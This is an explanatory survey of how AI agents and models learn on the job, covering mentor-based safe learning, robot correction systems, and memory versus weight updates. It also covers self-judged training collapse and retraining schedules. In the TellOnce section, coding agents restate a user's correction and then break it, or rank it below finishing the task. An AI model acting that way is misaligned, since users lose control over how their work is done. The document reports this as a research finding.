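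The argument applies to any event that has never happened, so the agent is also less likely to try harmless new things, such as cooking a new dish, until the mentor has tried them. In a forum post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act, and that it is unclear how useful an agent pessimistic enough to be safe would be.

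This agent can outperform its mentor because it observes rewards. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a coin, and the agent learns to prefer the one that gives more reward. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues don't use rewards and can only learn to imitate. However, Plaut and colleagues prove how fast regret and questions fall, whereas Cohen and Hutter prove only what happens eventually. Cohen and Hutter's Bayesian agent must include the real world among the possibilities it considers, and in a complex environment its calculations are too large to carry out.

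Cohen and Hutter also give a reason to have mentors choose actions instead of watching for danger. A mentor may not recognise that the agent's actions are leading to disaster, but may still be very unlikely to carry out such a complicated sequence themselves.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. One reason is that the agent has to ask about every region of the space of possible situations, and this space grows very quickly with the number of measurements. The table uses the growth rate from the 2025 paper and leaves out constant factors.

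| Measurements describing a situation | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 thousand |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10 billion trillion |

An X-ray image has far more than ten pixels. The agent could avoid many of these questions by starting with a set of recorded examples, as Plaut and colleagues suggest, but they haven't analysed that case.

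**A known set of policies.** The agent needs a list of candidate policies that includes the mentor's policy or a close match. Nobody can write such a list for a doctor's judgement, and a general one would be enormous. For a set with a VC dimension of 10 and an error of 0.0001, the 2024 paper's upper bound on the list's length is about $10^{56}$ policies, and the algorithm has to keep a weight for each.

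**Transfer between similar situations.** Local generalization fails if the risk jumps suddenly, for example if any spot over 3 mm is much more dangerous. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the situation would then place 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent doesn't have to know this description, but it has to measure distances in it perfectly, which no current method can do. The network that had learned to play CoinRun probably didn't represent the coin at all, so its representation of a level with a moved coin could be indistinguishable from that of a familiar level. Still, some assumption of this kind is necessary, because without one, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even with a simple set of policies and random inputs.

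The theory also assumes that the mentor's policy never changes. If medical guidelines changed, the program would keep treating the old answers as precedents.

**A competent mentor.** All of Plaut and colleagues' guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. A doctor who is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely, and an agent that matches the doctor perfectly does no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI in applications where no mentor is almost always safe. In the simulations of *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), data from a mistaken expert could be useless to a learner, and data from a hostile one could leave it worse off than no data.

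Asking for help requires an available mentor, and it may become impractical to give every agent a human supervisor as the number of agents grows. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing, which always earns zero. Acting earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount. The agent starts with a policy that works in familiar situations. In situations that aren't too different from those, it acts until the results show that acting does harm. In all other situations, it does nothing.

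If the situations keep coming from the same source, the learner's average regret goes to zero. But it learns by making bad, though not catastrophic, mistakes, which a mentor could have prevented. It also learns nothing when it doesn't act, so if every situation is very unfamiliar, it can never safely find out where acting would help.

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study an agent that learns from recordings of an expert and then moves to a different environment, such as a car that learned on dry roads and then has to drive in a blizzard. The agent also gets recordings of the expert in the new environment, but these don't show the expert's actions, much as dashcam footage shows the road but not the steering. The agent follows one policy that fits all the original recordings and compares it with a small group of others that fit them equally well. It stops as soon as one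 of these would act differently.

Goel and colleagues prove that, with enough recordings, such an agent rarely stops in the original environment, and that it does almost as well as the expert in the new one until it stops. Their guarantees weaken gradually when the expert's policy is not in the known set.

Both alternatives work only if the agent can stop safely. A car in a blizzard may be able to pull over, but a surgical robot can't stop halfway through an operation unless a surgeon is there to take over.

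## Do agents that are helped need less help later?

An agent that has learned from an answer shouldn't have to ask the same thing again, so a good test of learning on the job is whether the agent needs less help over time while doing its work at least as well as before.

A fall in the number of questions doesn't by itself show that an agent has learned. The greeting robot could stop asking questions by calling every unfamiliar guest "sir", without learning any faces. The number can also fall because fewer new guests arrive in winter, or because people have given up correcting the robot. The surest safeguard is to compare the agent with a copy that is given the same tasks but never learns.

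### Robots that people rescue

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) describes Sirius, a system in which a person and a robot arm share the work. The robot starts with a policy trained on a small number of human demonstrations. The person watches constantly and takes over with a hand controller when the robot makes a mistake or is about to. Meanwhile, a computer trains a new policy on everything recorded so far, and the robot switches to it for the next round.

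Like Intervention Weighted Regression, Sirius gives extra weight to the rare takeovers. It sorts the recorded actions into four kinds and decides what share of the training each kind should have. It then multiplies the influence of each action by

$$w = \frac{\text{share wanted}}{\text{share in the recordings}}$$

Suppose the recordings have the shares in the second column:

| Kind of action | Share in the recordings | Share wanted | Multiplier |
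|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot's actions just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot's other actions | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |

Sirius does not train the robot on its last 15 actions before a takeover, because they probably made the person step in. Those actions last about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. In simulation, the robot did better when takeovers counted for half of the training than when they counted for a larger or smaller share.

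The researchers tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, fitting gears onto shafts and packing a coffee pod. After three rounds, the robot's success rate without help was 8% higher in simulation than with the best earlier methods, and 27% higher on real hardware. The person's share of the actions fell on all four tasks.

This result passes both parts of the test. The operator rescued every failing attempt, so the pair always finished the task, and letting the robot fail can't explain why takeovers became rarer. The operator may have become quicker at rescuing the robot, which would also lower the share, but the robot succeeded more often without help, so it did learn. However, each task had only one operator, and another person might have stepped in more or less often.

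The fall in takeovers did not free the operator, who still had to watch the robot constantly. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, addressed this with a failure detector that lets several robots work at once and call an operator when something goes wrong. Each robot's neural network turns its camera pictures into lists of numbers, and the detector uses these to compare the run so far with every recorded demonstration:

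$$\lambda = \min_n \sum_{i,j} \mu^{(n)}_{ij}\, c^{(n)}_{ij}$$

Here $c^{(n)}_{ij}$ is how much moment $i$ of demonstration $n$ differs from moment $j$ of the run, and $\mu^{(n)}_{ij}$ is how strongly the detector pairs the two moments. The detector picks the pairing that makes the sum smallest, so $\lambda$ is the distance to the most similar demonstration. If $\lambda$ rises above a level that successful runs rarely reach, the robot queues a request and the next free operator takes over.

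After some failures, such as the robot tipping over a cup of marbles, nobody can finish the task from that state. ARMADA therefore moves the robot back to the last point at which $\lambda$ was no more than a fifth of its current value, while the operator puts the objects back.

Yu and colleagues tested ARMADA with real robots and operators on four tasks, including hanging up a mug and folding a towel. Over three rounds, with retraining after the first and second, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But ARMADA needed more help than Sirius in the first round because of the rewinding, so it could still have needed more help after the larger drop. The success rates are better evidence that the robots learned. They rose by 25.9% on average, more than four times the gain with Sirius.

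The detector's accuracy, averaged over failed and successful runs, was nearly 95% across the four tasks, although it was 80% for hanging up the mug in a separate comparison. It can be slow to detect a small early mistake, and it may raise a false alarm when the robot is just slow.

In another test, three robots folded towels at once, in 20-minute rounds. The operators spent more than twice as much time making corrections as with one robot. So ARMADA doesn't necessarily reduce the hours people work, but people spend more of that time helping instead of watching. They also still have to reset the objects by hand.

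More corrections would not fix every failure. After the retraining, robots still misjudged how far a mug had turned or how deep the gripper was on the cup. Yu and colleagues attribute these failures to the robots' perception, which copying a person's movements can't fully correct.

*Precise and dexterous robotic manipulation via human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that uses human corrections within reinforcement learning. The robot can in principle keep improving by trial and error after the person stops correcting it, whereas Sirius and ARMADA learn by imitation.

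### Corrections stored as rules

A language-model agent that has stored a correction as a note doesn't always follow it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, measured this with 32 long transcripts from one programmer's work with coding agents over about two months. They found 142 cases where the agent's behaviour went against one of the programmer's corrections. From these they made 19 tasks that tested 29 preferences, such as cleaning up afterwards, and removed the preferences from the instructions. They then gave six models the earlier corrections in different forms:

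| What the agent received | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with a way to check each one | 70.1% |

Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. Others treated it as less important than finishing the task.

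TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built in response, turns each correction into a rule with a stated scope, such as one project or all projects. It doesn't store instructions meant for a single task. When the agent's behaviour can be checked, the system also writes a test for the rule. It tries the test on invented examples where the agent follows the rule, breaks it, or does something the rule doesn't cover, and uses the test only if the test judges every example correctly. If the agent fails the test during later work, the system can block the action or send the answer back for revision.

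To see whether corrections carried over, the researchers had language models play users who corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. They then froze the stored rules and gave the agents new tasks without corrections. The table shows how often an answer broke at least one of the user's preferences. ClawArena contains general assistant tasks, and the MemoryArena tasks involve planning trips. PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems at following preferences.

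| Tasks and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

On the tasks themselves, the agents with memory never scored more than 1.6 points below the agents without it. These users would therefore have had to repeat themselves less often while getting work of about the same quality.

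The tests helped much more on ClawArena than on the travel tasks. When GPT-5.6 Luna got the same relevant rules as plain text, it broke preferences in 49.8% of its ClawArena answers, compared with 34.7% with the full system. On the travel tasks, the rates were 14.3% with plain text and 13.6% with the full system.

Corrections about how to solve a problem carried over less well than preferences did. After learning from 60 programming tasks, the two GPT models scored only 1.8 and 1.6 points higher on their first attempts at new ones. After the simulated user had also helped with the new tasks, the gains were 0.6 points for Luna and 5.4 for Sol.

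### Corrections trained into the weights

A rule has to be something a user can put into words. Changing the weights lets an agent learn from what people do as well. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Echo* with a large number of real users, on a tool that suggests code while developers at Tencent Cloud type. When the tool is about to make a suggestion, their program records the code just before and just after the cursor. It waits until the developer has finished with that spot, then treats whatever code now stands between the two recorded pieces as the right answer. Another language model shortens this to the piece the developer needed at the time.

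Training on these answers raised the share of suggestions that developers accepted from 25.7% to 35.7%. The developers had to write the code anyway, so this help took no extra effort. Developers may accept a suggestion that contains a mistake, but they have a reason to correct it because they are responsible for the code they keep.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models with the log-ratio signal on the 14,000 real conversations with older models. An automatic judge preferred the answers of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to a reference model's answers 49.3% of the time before training and 51.9% after. Qwen3-8B's score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The judge's preference for the smaller Qwen3-4B rose more, from 37.9% to 46.1%.

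Those conversations came from a collection chosen because it contained feedback. With a random sample, Qwen3-8B improved only about half as much. Training Qwen3-4B to copy the older models' answers lowered its score with the judge to 18.9%, so the gains didn't come from copying.

The same method quickly adapted a model to a simulated user's taste. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted again. The same language model played the user and judged the answers, so a real person might have noticed less improvement.

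### Notes and weights compared

In a fair comparison of the two approaches, a model should learn the same lessons both ways. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did this with two text games whose rules the models had to work out. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. The feedback came from the games, not from people.

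The model wrote notes on what it had learned from its games, and the researchers either put these notes in its prompt or trained them into its weights. In training, a copy of the model read the notes while the original played without them, and each update moved the original's word probabilities closer to the copy's.

| Game and model | No notes | Notes in the prompt | Notes trained into the weights |
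|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |

The table shows the share of games won. Notes in the prompt eventually stopped helping because they took up more and more of the model's context window. Training removed that limit, and the model could start a new set of notes.

Both routes depended on good notes. The model won only 10.9% of Sokoban games when its prompt contained raw recordings of play instead of notes, and 7.8% after training on those recordings, hardly better than with neither notes nor recordings. In Frozen Lake, the small model's own notes helped it more than a larger model's did, possibly because the larger model's notes described strategies the small model couldn't carry out.

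Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, compared notes and weights on office and AI research tasks. As in most real work, the agent gets one attempt at each task and one piece of feedback. They measured learning against an unchanged copy of the agent on the same series of $T$ tasks:

$$J_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(\text{learning agent}) - u_t(\text{unchanged copy})\big]$$

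Here $u_t$ is the score on task $t$. A simulated user with a hidden marking scheme gave a score and a comment after each task. If later tasks are easier, both agents benefit, so the difference isn't affected.

A low score doesn't show the agent a better way to do the task, so Tan and colleagues' method, Self-Rewarded Exploration, gives it more practice without asking the user for more help. The agent attempts the task seven more times in copies of the original files. The original model, with its weights unchanged, turns the user's feedback into a marking scheme and scores the new attempts. If the new attempts average 0.5, training makes the agent more likely to repeat one that scored 0.8 and less likely to repeat one that scored 0.3.

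The agent was Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small model. The table shows its average gain in points over the unchanged copy.

| Method | What changes | 1,800 research tasks | 2,000 office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSkill | Stored skills | −1.07 | −6.50 |
| CASCADE | Stored examples of past successes | +2.49 | +0.92 |
| REINFORCE++ | Weights, from the one real attempt | +5.63 | −0.44 |
| Self-Rewarded Exploration | Weights, with seven practice attempts | +10.66 | +4.54 |

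Changing the weights worked better partly because of the extra practice. Without it, weight updates beat stored examples on the research tasks but not on the office tasks. Small models often failed to read their stored skills or couldn't carry them out, so the results may apply less to larger models. TellOnce got the best results with notes, using stronger models and tests that made the agent follow its rules.

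### When learning from feedback makes a model worse

In these experiments, either the feedback was accurate or researchers had filtered the data. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when a small model trains on its own work every night and nobody checks the lessons. It covered 127 runs of up to a year, all with simulated users.

In most of the runs, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights shopped for customers in WebShop, a mock online shop. It attempted 30 purchases a day. At night, a judge picked the attempts that seemed to have gone well, and the model trained on these and other recent lessons. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In the mornings, the model was tested on 50 tasks it never trained on and scored from 0 to 100.

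Kongsilp first compared different judges over two weeks. These are average exam scores:

| Who chose the lessons | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| A program that knew the true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, after reading the customer's reaction | 45 | 23 |

A model that never trained scored 14 on day 14, so the models that judged themselves lost most of what they had gained. In five year-long runs, models that judged themselves and read the customer's reaction peaked at about 52 on day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three of the runs at zero. In the only year-long run that used the true outcome, the model scored between 55 and 64 from the second week onwards.

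Scores fell with all four adapter designs that Kongsilp tried, including some that protected earlier learning, so catastrophic forgetting may not explain the decline.

The likelier cause is that the judge accepted failed attempts as training examples. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of the exam tasks, and usually browsed until it ran out of steps. It improved almost entirely by learning to finish the purchase. After two weeks with the true outcome as judge, it bought something 99% of the time. If the judge accepts an attempt in which the model bought nothing, training makes the model less likely to buy. The model then fails more often the next day, so the judge can accept even more failed attempts. Models that collapsed completely bought something only 4% of the time.

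When the shopping model judged itself, between 17% and 47% of the lessons were failures. Kongsilp therefore used a second small model as the judge, which read the customer's request and reaction but never saw what the shopping model had done. The judge stayed fixed, so the shopping model couldn't influence its judgments.

The first version of the judge worked fairly well with customers who reacted plainly. Kongsilp then made the customers more lifelike, so that some gave up politely, and built a second version. In one case, the model failed to buy a pair of shoes and the customer left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The judge gave this conversation the top score, with 92% confidence. Three of the five runs collapsed after the first night, each because of one to three lessons like this.

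The first night provides the best evidence that bad lessons caused the collapse, because all the models started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs across the three versions of the judge included a failed attempt in the first night's training, and six of those seven ended with a score between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything. Each run had between zero and six lessons on the first night, so a single bad one could be most of the training.

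Across 97 of the two-week runs, a higher share of failures among the lessons also strongly predicted a lower final score (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can supply only failures. Among the models that judged themselves, the share of failures predicted the score only weakly, so something else may have contributed to their decline. Unlike the models judged by the true outcome, they also retried attempts they had judged bad and trained on the successful retries.

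The third version of the judge first checks whether the customer gave a clear verdict on the result. If not, the model learns nothing from that attempt. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the judge counted as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. However, the share of plain acceptances it recognised also fell, from 70% to 59%.

After two weeks, four of the five runs with this judge scored 53 to 60, close to the 63 with the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from one give-up on the first night. The other four later fell to 36 to 44 on day 30 and 9 to 22 on day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had received only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the models judged by the true outcome. This shortage may have caused the decline, but some earlier runs kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer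 lessons. Kongsilp does not identify the cause and suggests testing whether models judged by the true outcome also decline when limited to two lessons a day.

Of the judges tested for 60 days or more, only the true outcome prevented the decline. The third version delayed it, but that success may not carry over to other customers, because Kongsilp built this version after seeing the second one fail and gave it an almost identical case of giving up as an example.

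In a second set of tests, the models worked in customer service. Even a perfect reading of the customer would not have reliably shown whether the agent had done its task, because customers couldn't see the company's database. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it warmly, although it hadn't canceled them. The judge read such thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that a model with 1.7 billion weights completed fell from 23% to 4%, though an owner who counted only complaints might have thought the agent was doing well.

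Tencent's developers could see what their code did, and Tan and colleagues' simulated users had a marking scheme. Kongsilp concludes that an agent should learn from a person's judgment only when that person can check the result, and that it otherwise needs other evidence that the work succeeded.

### Did the agents keep their older skills?

An agent that learns to do its current work with less help may also get worse at tasks it isn't currently asked to do. Several of the researchers who changed a language model's weights tested for this.

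| Study | Source of the feedback | What the researchers retested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Real users' stored messages | Knowledge, and maths and coding | Qwen3-8B improved on both; Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on maths and coding |
| *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* | Two text games | Following instructions | Close to the original |
| Tan and colleagues | A simulated user | Seven general tests | 52.87 after the office tasks, compared with 52.91 before |
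| Kongsilp | Checks of the true outcome | Telephone support, which the agent never practised | Fell from 32% to 10% for the larger model |

In the Frozen Lake tests, the model kept its ability to follow instructions when it trained on its own answers, but lost some of it when it trained on answers written by the version with the notes. Kleine Buening and colleagues also taught a model three preferences in turn, over 500 exchanges each, and it kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. The preferences were compatible, though, so the model never had to give one up for another.

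Forgetting was a smaller risk for the robots because Sirius and ARMADA trained a separate policy for each task and kept the original demonstrations in the training data. TellOnce doesn't change the weights, so it can't cause this kind of forgetting, although a badly scoped rule could still interfere with other work.

In Kongsilp's customer-service tests, a skill declined even though every lesson was correct. The models practised airline and shop tasks, but about three quarters of their lessons came from the airline tasks because they succeeded at those more often. The larger model's airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its telephone support score fell by 22 percentage points. The telephone support score fell in all six runs judged by the true outcome. The exams were small, and Kongsilp didn't run an untrained model for comparison. Replaying a balanced mixture of lessons might prevent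 the loss, but Kongsilp has not tried it.

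## How does scheduled retraining work, and when is it enough?

When engineers retrain a model, they normally compare the new version with the old one before anyone relies on it, and they keep the old one in case the new one turns out worse. Kongsilp's shopping models, however, were trained every night and put back into use each morning, no matter how low their test scores were.

### One cycle

A payment company's fraud model scores how likely each payment is to be fraudulent, and the company blocks payments with high scores. Updating a large language model takes the same steps as updating the fraud model, but people do different work in them.

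| Step | Fraud model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Analysts track missed fraud and wrongly blocked payments | Staff review complaints and samples of answers |
| Collect and label data | Customers, banks and merchants report fraud | Engineers choose newer text; annotators write or compare answers |
| Train | Engineers choose which months of data to use | Engineers continue training the existing model, then repeat the post-training |
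| Test against the old version | Engineers run both on payments that neither has seen; managers approve the change | Testers run standard exams and try to provoke harmful answers |
| Release in stages | Engineers give the new version a share of the payments | A small group of users gets the new version first |
| Keep a way back | An engineer on call can restore the old version | Engineers keep the old version available |

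For a fraud model, the longest wait is for labels. The company usually learns that a payment was fraudulent when a bank reports it, or when the cardholder disputes it and gets the money back (a chargeback). *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) describes a payment risk model whose labels combine both kinds of report. For payments made in April and May 2026, the paper uses the labels that had arrived by October 26. Payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026).

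Merchants can also mark payments as fraudulent, and the payment company Stripe feeds these reports into its model, as Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* explains. Examples of fraud are still scarce because only about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, according to Stripe's *How we built it*. In a Stripe talk published by InfoQ, the test data for an example model is already two months old when the model goes live.

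While they wait for labels, engineers can check whether the payments themselves look different. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 transactions with artificial changes added. The monitoring caught every change in the mix of payments, but it missed a change that affected which payments were fraudulent without affecting how the payments looked. No method can detect that kind of change without labels, and fraudsters have a strong incentive to cause it.

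In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who maintain models at companies and found that most of the technical steps in the cycle were automatic. People still label data and take turns being on call. Banks may also want somebody to approve each update. *ChequeMark* (2026), which describes a fraud model for business deposits, proposes that poor performance should only raise an alert, and that retraining on 12 months of labelled data should begin only after staff approve it.

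### Replacing the old version

A test on past data can miss problems that appear with new data, so engineers often release a model in stages. In a shadow deployment, the new version scores live cases while the old one still makes the decisions. In a canary release, the new version first decides a small share of cases.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, simulated a two-stage canary release. The new model handles 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels. It then handles every case until 600 more have labels, while the old model stays ready. If the new model does clearly worse than the old one, or the incoming data looks corrupted, the system goes back to the old model.

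To stay for good, the new model must also win a comparison based on the cases that only one of the two got right:

$$z = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}}$$

Here $a$ is the number of cases that only the new model got right, and $b$ is the number that only the old model got right. The new model stays in use only if $z$ is at least 1. If $a$ is 40 and $b$ is 24, $z$ is 2 and the new model stays. If $a$ is 34 and $b$ is 30, $z$ is 0.5 and the old model returns.

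These checks take time because each stage has to wait for labels. When a retrain was counted as equal to one wrong prediction, removing both stages improved the results on 11 of 13 data streams, probably because the checks delayed good models more than they stopped bad ones. But the score counted every error equally, and a company may care more about avoiding one disastrous release than about avoiding many small errors.

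### Updating a language model

To avoid the cost of retraining from scratch, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, 2026) continued training six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on educational web pages collected after each model's original data ended. Five of the six models improved on questions about later news, and five improved on questions about earlier news. Each model's average score on 13 general tests stayed within one percentage point of its starting value.

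The models probably kept their older knowledge because 60% to 70% of the web addresses were already in earlier collections, so the training repeated a lot of old material. There was also some forgetting that the averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about later news, OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 25% of the questions and from right to wrong on 13%. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) deliberately mixed in old data and, on general web text, got results comparable to retraining from scratch with 2.6 times less computation.

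The developers then have to repeat the post-training, which can undo part of the update. In Öncel and colleagues' tests, the gains remained after training on example answers. Training on preferences between answers reduced the gains in Llama-3.1-8B but increased them in OLMo2-7B.

### What starts the next cycle

The simplest approach is to retrain on a fixed schedule. In 2018, Stripe announced that it would train and evaluate new fraud models every day, according to Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*. With a fixed schedule, no labels are needed to decide when to retrain, but the timing doesn't depend on whether anything has changed.

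An error threshold triggers retraining when a model's recent error rate gets too high. Suppose a model is normally wrong 24% of the time, and engineers retrain it when it gets more than 27% of its last 200 predictions wrong. With so few predictions, chance alone typically moves the error rate by about 3 percentage points, so this threshold would often cause false alarms. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but let more errors build up before the engineers retrained the model.

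Statistical drift detectors are designed to ignore such chance variation. The best known, ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), keeps a list of recent results and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part at different points. It signals drift if the error rates of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, and then drops the older results. In a standard version, the difference must exceed

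$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of results in the two parts, $n$ is their total, and $\delta$ sets how many false alarms the engineers will tolerate. With 250 results in each part and a $\delta$ of 0.002, the error rates must differ by 23.5 percentage points. A detector with such a short list can miss a slow decline completely.

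### How long to wait

A simple model shows how to choose an interval for the calendar. Suppose one retrain costs $C$, and the daily cost of the model's staleness grows by $d$ each day. If engineers retrain every $T$ days, the average cost per day is

$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{dT}{2}$$

The first term spreads the cost of the retrain over the interval. The second is the average cost of staleness, which rises steadily from 0 to $dT$. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

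$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{d}}$$

With $C = 800$ and $d = 4$, the best interval is 20 days. Retraining and staleness then cost 40 a day each, or 80 in total. The interval doesn't have to be exact, since retraining every 10 or 40 days raises the total to 100 a day.

Late labels can matter more than a badly chosen interval. If labels take 30 days to arrive, a new model is already 30 days out of date when it is deployed, which adds $4 \times 30 = 120$ a day. The best interval is still 20 days, because retraining more often doesn't make the labels arrive sooner.

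When little changes, $d$ is small and engineers can wait a long time between retrainings. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) compared schedules for ten kinds of model that forecast sales at Walmart and other retailers. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most models' forecasts got less than 5% worse even after a year without retraining, because demand was stable. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) recommends retraining less often where the business allows, because the frequency greatly affects energy use.

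Staleness matters only for the cases the model has to handle. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of a property firm whose customers ask only about mansions. If only the prices of studio apartments have changed, the firm gains little by retraining its model.

They used past data to find the best fixed interval, and also the best threshold for a measure of staleness that takes customers' questions into account. They then compared the costs with those of the best possible schedule in hindsight:

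| Task | Fixed interval | Staleness threshold | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting flight delays | 5% above the ideal | 6% above | 86% above |
| Predicting electricity price movements | 64% above | 8% above | 286% above |

A well-chosen fixed retraining schedule was good enough for flight delays but not for electricity prices. ADWIN did badly on both because it doesn't account for the cost of retraining. On the electricity data, it retrained 20 times, while the ideal schedule averaged about 2 retrains.

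### When future performance is uncertain

The interval formula assumes that engineers know how fast the model will get worse. In practice, they may have only a few earlier versions to judge by. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat future performance as uncertain. They measure the total cost over $T$ periods as

$$\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t$$

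where $R$ is the number of retrains and $e_t$ is the share of predictions that the current model gets wrong in period $t$. The ratio $\alpha$ is the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If a wrong prediction costs 5 dollars and the model makes 1,000 predictions per period, a 500-dollar retrain has an $\alpha$ of 0.1.

The method starts from records of how earlier versions performed on later data. A simple regression uses these to forecast how often any version, including those not yet trained, will be wrong in any future period. Each forecast is a probability distribution, and the method combines the forecasts into two distributions of total cost, one for retraining now and one for keeping the current model. It retrains if the 95th percentile, the cost that a choice has only a 5% chance of exceeding, is lower for retraining.

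Suppose keeping the model would typically cost 3.0 but has a 5% chance of costing more than 4.0. Retraining would typically cost 3.1, with a 5% chance of costing more than 3.6. The method retrains in this case because doing so raises the typical cost only slightly and reduces the risk of a much higher one.

This approach had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, averaged over a range of $\alpha$ values. On electricity prices, it retrained 2.5 times per run on average when $\alpha$ was 0.1, and almost never when $\alpha$ was 0.9. ADWIN retrained once on average in both cases. The method still retrained too rarely when retraining cost little. The ideal schedule would have retrained 5.6 times and reached 83% accuracy, compared with the method's 75%. According to Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, engineers need only a rough estimate of $\alpha$ and some records of past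 performance to use the method.

### Comparing the triggers

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the three triggers in 3,933 simulated runs. The data came from an artificial task, records of network attacks, and loans that borrowers repaid or defaulted on. The drift was abrupt, gradual or recurring. In recurring drift, the right answers switched back and forth between two patterns. Each run allowed only 5, 10 or 20 retrains, and the old model stayed in use until the new one was ready.

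In some runs, the model also updated incrementally after every case, as soon as the right answer arrived. In those runs, the choice of retraining trigger made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons, and never retraining worked just as well. On the artificial task, accuracy after the drift began was about 77% with every policy.

In the other runs, the model stayed frozen between retrains, and the trigger mattered a lot. These are the accuracies on the artificial task after the drift began:

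| Trigger | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a fixed schedule clearly performed best under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, it did worse than both other triggers because the scheduled dates coincided with the switches only by luck. However, its 4.1-point gap to the error-threshold trigger could be due to chance.

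The error threshold did badly because false alarms triggered retraining. Dasari had set it at 27%, close to the normal error rate of about 24%. In runs where a new model was ready quickly, false alarms used up all the allowed retrains before the drift began. ADWIN retrained too rarely under gradual drift, using only 30% of its allowed retrains.

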